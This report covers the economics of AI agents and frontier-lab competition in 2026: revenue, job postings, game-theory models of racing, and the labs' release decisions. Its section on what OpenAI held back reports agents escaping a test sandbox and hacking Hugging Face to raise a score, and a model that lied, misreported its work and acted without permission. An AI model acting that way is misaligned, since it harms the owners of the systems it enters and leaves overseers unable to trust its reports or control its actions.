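Salesforce is already adding revenue from its AI agent and data products. Annual recurring revenue from these products was recently about $3.9 billion, roughly 8% of the company's sales. Its AI agents and features carried out 7.2 billion tasks in the latest quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026).

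Salesforce has also agreed this year to spend almost $12 billion on three companies. Two of them sell agents that automate customer service, which could reduce the number of people who need a Salesforce account. Salesforce would presumably rather sell those agents itself than lose the accounts to another firm's agents.

### When a lab competes with its customers

Some software firms buy models from a lab that also sells a rival product. Cursor's coding tool, for example, can run on Claude but competes with Claude Code.

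The lab has a cost advantage. Suppose a firm like Cursor charges $20 a month and pays the lab $12 for each user's tokens, which leaves $8 for everything else. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the tokens cost the lab about $1.80. The lab could sell a similar tool for $15 and keep $13.20, compared with the $10.20 it makes by selling the tokens. If the other firm matched the price, it would have only $3 left. (The lab also has to pay for research and staff, but it would have most of those costs anyway.)

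Competition from other labs is the main constraint on the lab. A coding tool that offers several models can steer its users towards GPT or Gemini, and the lab then loses the $10.20 as well. If one lab were far ahead for a long time, the firms that build on its models would have no comparable alternative.

OpenAI released more than 20 products on the day it introduced dots. *OpenAI fights Muse with Dots* (Oreskovic, 2026) links to a report that describes one of them as a potential competitor to Google's office software. Meanwhile, Thomson Reuters has developed its own language model, which it hopes to sell. The model could also make the company less dependent on the labs.

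### Agents between a business and its buyers

Personal agents such as Muse and dots can hurt a business without offering a similar product. When someone books a $200 hotel room on a travel site, the site might keep $30 as commission. It can also show the traveller advertisements and suggest a hire car. If the traveller asks an agent for a quiet room near the station, the agent may compare ten sites or book directly with the hotel. If it books directly, the hotel saves the $30 commission and the travel site earns nothing. Because the agent's maker has some control over which hotels the agent considers, it could later ask the hotel for a fee.

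Investors seem to expect both winners and losers. Muse's release moved the share prices of companies that might benefit from such agents and of those that might suffer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI takes on Meta with dots agent in autonomous AI push*. The valuation of Instinct, a start-up with a similar agent, quadrupled to $10 billion in just over a month.

Some businesses gave agents access on terms the businesses set. On 2 December, Salesforce introduced ChatGPTforce, which lets ChatGPT and dots use a customer's sales records. Salesforce already had similar connections to Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. A salesperson can now update those records by talking to ChatGPT. According to Wheatley, Salesforce told reporters that a customer's existing permissions and controls still apply. If this means each salesperson still needs a Salesforce account, the company can continue to charge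 per user as long as its customers keep their staff.

Others try to keep agents out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon argued that agents must identify themselves and respect a shop's decision to exclude them. Perplexity replied that an agent has the same rights as the customer it works for. If courts side with Amazon, large shops could refuse agents or charge for access. Small shops would gain less because they need the sales.

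Regulation can also slow the release of these agents. OpenAI launched dots in September, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Oreskovic's newsletter suggests strict privacy laws as a possible reason.

### The growth of agent use and the bills

Agents now account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as agentic if it is part of a response that ends with a request to use a tool.

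| Month | All tokens, trillions | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 483.3 | 76.8% |

The number of agentic tokens rose about 200-fold in the year to September 2026. Token counts exaggerate the shift to agents, though, because a typical agent or coding request takes 48,000 to 61,000 tokens, while other requests average about 9,500. In a sample from June to October 2026, agent and coding tasks used two thirds of the tokens but made up only about a quarter of the requests, judging by those averages.

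Customers pay for all these tokens, and by June some were complaining about the cost. Axios reported on a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. A saving of less than 10% can still be worth more than the AI costs, and the figure leaves out any extra sales.

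A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand, and the sum is surprisingly large given that Anthropic's five biggest customers spent an average of about $190 million a month in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the quarter after the complaints, even after price cuts and discounts. Customers seem to have bargained for lower prices more often than they cut back, but they may still be reluctant to commit to one lab for long. The finance chief of Fireblocks told Axios that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet in this market, because any lab could jump ahead with its next model.

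### Job postings after Claude Code 2.0

Borri and colleagues also studied whether companies more exposed to agents hire more slowly. They used 34.8 million American job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies and inferred each company's exposure from its share price, much as three of them had done in their earlier study of model releases. For each company, they estimated

weekly share return = α + β × growth in agentic tokens + *b* × market return

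over 26 weeks. A high β means that the shares tended to do well in weeks when agent use grew quickly, whatever the rest of the market did. So the most exposed companies are those that investors seemed to expect to *gain* from agents, perhaps by needing fewer staff.

The main test uses the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. Borri and colleagues fixed each company's β just beforehand, then compared its average monthly job postings after the release with its average for July to September. They adjusted for industry and for characteristics such as size, profitability and recent share performance.

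Over the next six months, postings grew 4.73% less for each standard deviation of extra exposure, which is roughly the difference between an average company and one more exposed than 84% of the others. For a company with the average number of postings, that means about 90 fewer postings out of 2,000. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 1.6% to 7.8%.

After six months, job postings were down about 6% in the most exposed quarter of companies and up about 1% in the least exposed quarter. After nine months, they were down only 1% in the most exposed quarter and up 7% in the least exposed, so most of the gap by then came from growth at the least exposed companies.

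The slowdown was mostly in non-senior jobs. After allowing for companies' exposure to AI in general, postings for these jobs grew 4.5% less per standard deviation, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.4% for senior jobs. But about nine tenths of all postings count as non-senior. Jobs that asked for at most one year of experience did no worse than jobs that asked for more, so the study provides little evidence that agents hurt beginners in particular.

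Advertised wages did not fall. They rose slightly more at exposed companies, though the difference is mostly insignificant once the study controls for industry and company characteristics. However, the wage figure is an average over all the jobs a company advertises, so it rises when a company posts fewer junior jobs, even if the pay for each job stays the same. The average could therefore hide a small fall in pay for comparable work.

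### Whether agents caused the slowdown

The study's strongest argument that the release caused the gap in job postings is that the gap wasn't there before. In every month from January 2024 to September 2025, companies with more exposure posted jobs at the same rate as others, within the margin of error. From October 2025 to June 2026, they posted fewer than others every month. Exposed companies also later mentioned AI agents more often in their reports and earnings calls, so the exposure measure, β, probably measures something about agents. Exposure to AI use that didn't involve tools had no clear effect on hiring.

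The pattern of the slowdown in job postings is less convincing as evidence that agents were replacing workers task by task, because the effect should then be larger where agents can do more of the tasks. The estimate for technology and telecoms companies was close to zero, although Claude Code is a tool for programmers, and the estimate for healthcare companies was the largest of any industry. Postings in production and transport slowed about as much as those in sales and office work. Standard measures of how far AI can do a company's jobs did not predict which companies would hire less.

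β may also reflect other events. The 26 weeks before Claude Code 2.0 began at the end of March 2025, days before President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and share prices first plunged and then rebounded. Agent use on OpenRouter happened to rise quickly that spring too. A company could therefore have a high β because its shares recovered well from the tariff news, and tariffs could affect its later hiring. The adjustments for industry and market movements remove some of this but probably not all. In favour of the study, a separate calculation that uses β from many different months also finds slower hiring, although the six-month effect is smaller, at 2.1%.

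Timing is another difficulty. The agentic share of tokens rose only from 8.5% to 10.3% in the month after the release and grew much faster from December, after other strong models appeared. The estimated hiring gap was widest in January 2026, at 7.6%, and fell to about 5.4% by June, while the number of agentic tokens grew thirteenfold. The monthly estimates are too imprecise to prove that the gap narrowed, but it clearly didn't grow in line with agent use.

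The study is good evidence that companies that investors linked to agents later hired more slowly, but much weaker evidence that Claude Code 2.0 was the reason. It also can't show how many jobs the economy gained or lost. If all companies had cut their postings equally, the comparison would have shown no difference. If workers had moved to less exposed companies, it would have shown a difference even with no overall loss of jobs. Borri and colleagues cite another study, by Hampole, Papanikolaou and others, in which growth at companies that adopted AI offset much of the effect on employment.

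### Young workers

Studies of young workers disagree about how much AI has affected their employment. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They attribute the gap mainly to reduced hiring. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

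Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak job market explains at least part of the decline. Agents can't explain the earliest part of the French decline, because it began more than two years before Anthropic first released Claude Code.

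## Why competition can make labs hurry

A lab is racing if it develops or releases AI models faster than it would if a rule held its rivals to the same pace. Nobody can observe what a lab would have done without competitors, so economists use economic models to work out when racing makes sense. Their results differ on how strong the pressure to race is, and even on whether labs end up going too fast.

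### A game between two labs

Suppose two equally strong labs each decide whether to build a much more capable agent now or hold back. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything. If either goes ahead, there is a 5% chance that the agent causes a disaster and each lab loses 90. Otherwise, the lab that finishes first gains 10 and the other loses 10.

A lab that goes ahead alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5. The lab that held back can expect −0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or −14. If both go ahead, each has an even chance of winning, so the market gains and losses cancel out and the risk of disaster leaves each lab with −4.5. Lab A's result comes first in each cell:

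| | Lab B holds back | Lab B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **Lab A goes ahead** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

Lab A does better by going ahead whatever Lab B does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if Lab B holds back, and −4.5 instead of −14 if Lab B goes ahead. Lab B is in the same position, so both go ahead and get −4.5, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

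The dilemma depends on the risk being low. At a 20% chance of disaster, a lab that goes ahead alone has an expected payoff of −10, so it would rather hold back if its rival does too. If the rival goes ahead, the lab does better by going ahead as well (−18 instead of −26). This is a stag hunt, a game with two stable outcomes, and both labs prefer the one in which both hold back.

The example follows the payoffs in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, which argues that the real race is plausibly a stag hunt. The game changes when the chance of disaster passes

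gain from winning / (gain from winning + cost of disaster)

which is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%, in the example. It would be 50% if a disaster were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it were 99 times as bad.

The size of the loss a lab suffers if its rival wins doesn't affect this threshold, because a rival that holds back can't win. But the larger that loss, the more a lab has to trust its rival before holding back makes sense. With a 20% chance of disaster and a loss of 10, holding back is the better choice if the lab is more than 44% sure that its rival will do the same. With a loss of 30, it would have to be more than 62% sure.

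The result also depends on the assumptions that the labs choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and that only the first agent can cause a disaster. If the slower lab's agent could cause one too, each lab would add to the danger by going ahead, and at a high enough risk both would hold back even without assurance that the other would. If the risk is very low and a lab gains more by winning than it would lose by coming second, both labs are better off going ahead, and there is no dilemma.

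### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, assumes that several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner takes 70% of full precautions, the chance of disaster is 30%.

When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each settles on a level of precautions equal to

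*μ* / (*e* × *n*)

up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, *μ* is how much skill can matter compared with cutting precautions, and *e* is enmity, which runs from 0, if a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team takes half of full precautions, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same values, it is 80%. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

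More information can increase the risk of disaster. In the two-team case with full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if teams learn their own skill, because weak teams then know they can win only by taking risks. It is also 67% if everyone's skill is public, because the leading team cuts precautions when it sees a rival close behind.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. If the market is large enough, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, much as both labs in the table go ahead and get −4.5.

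### A shared danger and a prize

Labs can also choose how fast to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs moving from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. If it goes faster, safety research has less time to build up. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and if none occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize.

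Two forces push the labs to hurry:

- **The shared danger.** A lab that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger, and its rivals benefit without paying. It bears the whole cost of its delay.
- **The contest.** A lab that slows down alone is less likely to win the prize. If all three slow down together, their chances stay the same.

In Gan's baseline, a month's delay reduces a lab's expected earnings by 0.25% because later income is worth less, and by another 2.5% because the lab is less likely to win. Delaying alone brings only a third of the safety benefit of a joint delay. The lab therefore accepts another month only if a month's delay by everyone would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, for example from 50% to about 54%. Under a common rule, no lab loses ground and the delay brings the full safety benefit, so a gain of 0.25% is enough.

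| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No shared-danger problem, but still a contest | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but still a shared danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

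Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total possible reduction. If the labs already count all the danger their own research adds, removing the contest cuts the chance only from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the total. The contest and the labs' failure to count all that danger each make the other's effect larger, so there is no single correct way to divide the reduction between them. Gan averages the shares from the two orders and attributes 65% to the contest.

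Of these figures, only the 69 months is a result of the model. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumed that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research. Gan then set the reward for speed at the level that would make labs choose that share. The model therefore can't show that real labs race this hard, but it shows how much a common rule would slow them down if they did.

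The starting risk matters a great deal. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for only 44% of the improvement on average. If the risk is below about 12%, no reward for speed would make the labs spend half of their compute on capability research. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those surveys weren't specifically about a fast race.

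The unlimited common rule is also close to a halt. At 0.06% of compute, capabilities advance mostly because the labs' total compute keeps doubling every six months. The rule with a 12-month limit is probably closer to what governments would consider, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe in this scenario.

The labs in Gan's model race hard even though the fitted contest doesn't reward speed very strongly. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by *e*^0.075, or about 1.08. Three months multiply them by *e*^0.225, or about 1.25. Against two equally fast rivals, a three-month lead raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33% to 1.25 / 3.25, or about 38%. A year's lead raises it to 55%, which still leaves a 45% chance of losing the market.

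### More labs, one careful lab and shared findings

Labs race faster as more of them join, because each has more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's baseline, two labs spend 11% of their compute on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four labs spend 95% and face an 81% chance. This result assumes that the danger depends on the labs' pace, not their number. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

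One lab limiting its own capability research reduces risk much less than a rule that applies to every lab. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Small cuts by one lab may not slow its rivals at all, and could make them speed up if the prize is smaller than Gan assumes.

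Requiring more safety work also doesn't stop labs from racing. If every lab had to raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would use all the rest for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, won't slow the race.

If the labs shared every research finding immediately, both forces would disappear. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also advance all three labs together, so each would weigh the full danger of its research against its own gain from earlier arrival. Each lab would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

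Gan calls this open source in its ideal form, but it requires much more than releasing open weights. The lab would have to publish all its research immediately, because any delay would give it a head start and keeping any research private would bring back a reason to hurry. Gan doesn't mention that foreign rivals could also use the findings.

### When the threat of a race prevents one

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a pace and keeps to it. If labs can respond to one another, a threat to race may keep both slow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two labs that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. Once a lab's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, but not before, a disaster could end both labs' profits at any moment.

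Suppose a lab's research at full speed makes its own profits grow by 50% a year and its rival's shrink by 40%. Suppose also that safety knowledge can keep up with research only at half speed. If both labs go at full speed, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both go at half speed, their profits grow by 5% a year, without any danger.

Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points to each lab's growth. If it also brings a disaster risk of less than 5% a year, the labs prefer to race, and no threat can keep them at half speed. If the risk is above 25%, a lab that is ahead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did, because half speed lowers its growth by only 25 points.

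Between 5% and 25%, both racing and restraint are stable. The labs can sustain restraint if each stays at the safe pace as long as the other does, and races forever once either speeds up. The threat to race is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Restraint is easier to sustain if safety knowledge advances faster, the danger is greater or the labs are more patient.

The threat works only if a lab notices that its rival has sped up. A lab could race in secret with models it hasn't released and build a lead that its rival can't erase by racing later. In the example, if labs value income 20% less for each year they wait for it and racing carries a 6% yearly risk of disaster, the threat no longer stops them from racing when rivals take more than about four months to see internal progress. At a 10% yearly risk, that delay can be as long as about 20 months before the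 threat fails.

The seven months between GPT-4's training and its release would be too long in the first case but not in the second. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator inside the labs, such as METR, could shorten the delay. But to sustain restraint, the evaluator would have to let rivals know how far each lab had got, and labs may consider that a trade secret.

An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models two labs that can stop racing but can never restart. The first lab to stop can't punish its rival by resuming the race, so it has to hope the rival notices and stops too. If labs learn of a rival's stop too slowly, racing forever becomes a stable outcome, in which disaster is eventually certain.

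Faster news doesn't always help if the labs distrust each other. In one of the paper's examples, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster within a year (if its unit of time is a year), and each lab thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. The effect of the average delay before a lab learns that its rival has stopped is then surprising:

- **More than about 2.3 years.** The labs can agree to stop on the same day, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped is too dangerous.
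- **Between about seven months and 2.3 years.** Each lab would rather wait for proof, so the agreement fails and both keep racing.
- **Less than about seven months.** Stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rival that is willing to stop will soon follow.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information can be harmful because it tempts teams to take risks when they learn how skilled their rivals are. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, labs learn whether a rival is keeping to the safe pace, which makes restraint easier. A monitoring scheme should therefore probably reveal whether a lab has broken an agreed limit, but not exactly how close the competitors are.

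### Why labs release in steps

The models so far cover how fast labs develop AI, but a lab also has to decide when to release it. In Zhang and colleagues' model of this decision, a lab's internal capability improves steadily, but each release has a fixed cost for testing, safety work and setting up the service.

Releasing every small improvement wouldn't pay, because it would attract few new customers. Waiting for a very large improvement wouldn't pay either, because the lab would lose sales in the meantime, and beyond a certain point there are few customers left to win. So the lab waits until its internal model is ahead of its public one by an amount *Δ*\* that satisfies

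*g* × *G′*(*Δ*\*) = *r* × [*G*(*Δ*\*) − *r* × *F*]

Here *G*(*Δ*) is the extra profit per year from a release that improves the public model by *Δ*, *G′* is how fast that profit rises with further improvement, *g* is the lab's rate of progress, *r* is its discount rate and *F* is the cost of a release. The left side is what the lab gains by waiting a little longer, and the right side is what it loses.

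The time between releases is *Δ*\* / *g*. If a lab improves by one unit a year and releases whenever it is a quarter of a unit ahead, it releases every three months. Four such labs taking turns would produce a new model about every three weeks. Stricter safety tests could make public releases rarer but larger by raising testing costs.

The release rule holds rivals fixed, so it doesn't show that a competitor's launch makes a lab hurry. In the accompanying model of demand, a rival's improvement actually reduces the value of further improvement to a lab, unless that lab already has more than about 68% of the market, because customers become harder to win. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs compete for a prize of fixed size, and who gets it depends partly on who arrives first.

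### Whether the labs go too fast

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the labs invest too little in better models. When a lab improves its model, it ignores both the profit its rivals lose and the benefit its customers get beyond what they pay. It has an incentive to invest too much if the rivals' loss is larger than the customers' extra benefit, and it invests too little if the loss is smaller.

Under the study's assumptions about demand and pricing, the ratio of the rivals' loss to the customers' gain is

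(1 − *s*₀ − *s*_f) / (1 − *s*_f)

where *s*_f is the lab's market share and *s*₀ is the share of alternatives such as open-weight models sold at cost. If *s*₀ is 0.3 and *s*_f is 0.2, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. For every dollar that customers gain without paying for it, rivals lose about 63 cents, so the improvement benefits others by 37 cents that the lab doesn't take into account.

The reason is that some of the lab's new customers come from models sold at cost, so nobody loses profit when they leave. In the example, these customers make up 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, of those who switch to the improved model.

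With the shares measured on OpenRouter, the ratio is 0.74. The formula always gives a ratio below 1 as long as some customers use alternatives sold at cost, so the data can show how large the shortfall is but not whether there is one. Other estimates of customers' sensitivity to price give ratios from 0.15 to 0.89. In a separate calculation that lets labs respond to one another, they also release less often than would be best for everyone.

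Gan finds that labs go too fast and Zhang and colleagues find that they invest too little, mostly because they count different things:

| Effect of going faster | Gan | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Business taken from rivals | Counted | Counted |
| Customers' gains from better models | Left out | Counted |
| Risk of catastrophe | Counted, but only the labs' own losses | Left out |

In Gan's model, customers lose nothing by waiting 69 months for better AI. Including their losses would make the best common pace faster, but also including the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs would make it slower again.

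A small risk of catastrophe is enough to reverse the other study's conclusion. Suppose an improvement gives customers $100 million in benefits they don't pay for and costs rivals $62.5 million, so that others gain $37.5 million overall. If a catastrophe would cost the rest of the world $1 trillion, raising its probability by about 1 in 27,000 would cancel that gain.

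## How the labs have behaved under competition

Economic models can show when labs have a reason to race, but not whether they actually race. In 2026, the labs released powerful agents in quick succession but also held some models back, and OpenAI did both within two days in September.

### Staying at the frontier or leaving

The labs' main argument against slowing down alone is that it hands the lead to someone else. Gan attributes this argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A lab that cuts back its research risks losing customers to a rival, and with them the money for its next model. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called this a trap in January 2026 because AI is "such a glittering prize" that people find it very hard to restrain. He doesn't expect quick help from politics either. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions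 to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's models possible, rejects this reasoning in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter published on 8 October. He notes that each American company believes it must get there first because only it would use the technology morally. He argues that no company or country is ready to build such AI safely, so it matters little which of them wins. He also thinks safety teams don't slow the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with their company's main goal of releasing the next model.

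Bengio grants that staff have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also uses the letter to recruit, asking readers to consider places like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

The labs' conduct does not completely fit either Amodei's view or Bengio's. If Amodei is right, a lab that pauses should lose ground while its rivals carry on. If Bengio is right, having careful people inside a lab should make little difference to what it releases.

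### Whether labs time their releases against rivals

Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic's median frontier release came one week after a rival's. This looks like a reaction, but chance could produce almost the same figure. Comparable models appeared more than once every two weeks in their data. If rivals released one exactly every 14 days and Anthropic drew its own dates from a hat, half of its releases would come within 7 days of the latest rival model. If rivals' releases were scattered at random, with an average gap of *m* days, the median wait would be

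*m* × ln 2

which is about 10 days for a gap of 14 days, and 7 days for a gap of 10. Crowded calendars can therefore explain the one-week figure without any reaction.

A week is also much too short to train a model, so a lab that reacts this fast can only change the launch date of a model it has already finished. OpenAI kept GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, so a lab could do this, but showing that one did would take evidence that it moved a launch date.

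It is also unclear whether OpenAI timed the launch of dots to compete with Meta. OpenAI introduced them on 29 September, a few weeks after Meta released Muse, and the press treated them as an answer to it. But that was also the day of OpenAI's developer conference, where the company usually presents new products, as 杨 (2026) notes in *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI had probably started work on dots before Muse came out, since such a service takes time to build. Competition may have had more effect on OpenAI's decision to start with a small group of customers. Without rivals, the company might have waited until it had the computing capacity to serve everyone.

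About seven weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra two days apart. OpenAI had slowed Astra down in August, three weeks after K3's release, which is the opposite of what a lab rushing to answer a competitor would do.

Price cuts are also hard to link to K3, because labs compete on price mainly by adding cheaper models, as OpenAI did with its Sol models in September. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the posted price of a closed model changed in only 4.8% of the months it was available. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts did slow its revenue growth in the third quarter, but Astra also came out that quarter, so it's unclear which competitor Anthropic was worried about.

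### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decisions between July and September are the best evidence so far of how a lab behaves when caution and competition conflict.

- **July.** OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
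- **7 August.** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra. It expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.
- **18 August.** OpenAI paused some model work. Altman said that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes acted against their intended goals.
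- **3 September.** OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.
- **28 September.** OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.
- **29 September.** OpenAI launched dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra.

Unlike the August decisions, the September one concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to 杨's summary of the Journal's report, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done, carried on with tasks without the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this was risky.

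OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that labs do not simply release whatever they have. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the company expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help, which is much of what customers pay for in an agent. OpenAI cancelled the release on the eve of its own conference, while it was preparing to list its shares.

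But the flaws would also have made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product. Few companies want an agent that claims to have finished a report when it hasn't, or that uses their accounts without asking. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to hold the model back even if it cared nothing about wider risks.

The cancellation didn't stop development for long either. By November, Artificial Analysis was publishing results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that model fixed the problems, customers waited only a month or two longer than planned.

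The August delay is a harder test of caution, because hacking ability mostly endangers people other than the customer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first announcing the problem, although it had by then confirmed that the model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

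OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. From tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This gives some reassurance about customers' use of the model, but the break-in happened during internal testing, where those safeguards weren't in place.

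OpenAI's rivals did not pause with it. Four days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, Anthropic published a 186-page report and argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a "script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra came out.

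Amodei's argument was right about the rivals, including his own company, but less accurate about how much a delay would hurt the lab that waited. OpenAI didn't visibly lose its position by delaying, and Mowshowitz lists Astra's strength among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter. A lab can apparently wait a few weeks and still compete. No leading lab has tried waiting six months alone, which is closer to what Amodei warns about.

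### How long labs test

Outsiders can't easily tell whether competition has shortened safety testing, because labs rarely publish when testing starts. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, after allowing months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra lasted at least 27 days, the time between its warning and the release, since the company had run some tests before the warning. That period isn't directly comparable to the seven months before GPT-4's release, because OpenAI didn't spend all of those months on safety. But testing a model for seven months would be very difficult now that frontier labs release a new model about every seven weeks. A lab would have to test several generations at once or sell models that its competitors had already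 overtaken.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that labs need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that the length of safety testing will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a lab to check its own models' alignment.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The leading labs have published safety frameworks that set out what they must do before training or releasing a dangerous model. Some of these rules depend on what competitors do.

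Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

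Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, and the company promised to press the US government for regulation if it ever used the clause. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had gone further and dropped its pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

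OpenAI can therefore lower its standards when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's promise to delay seems to lapse when a rival is ahead. Anthropic's condition matters more in a close race. The top lab on Epoch AI's index has changed every few months, and under such a rule a lab in second place would not have to wait, however dangerous its model was.

OpenAI's founding charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). OpenAI can avoid this obligation by judging that its rivals aren't safe enough, and Bengio accuses all the labs of believing this about their rivals.

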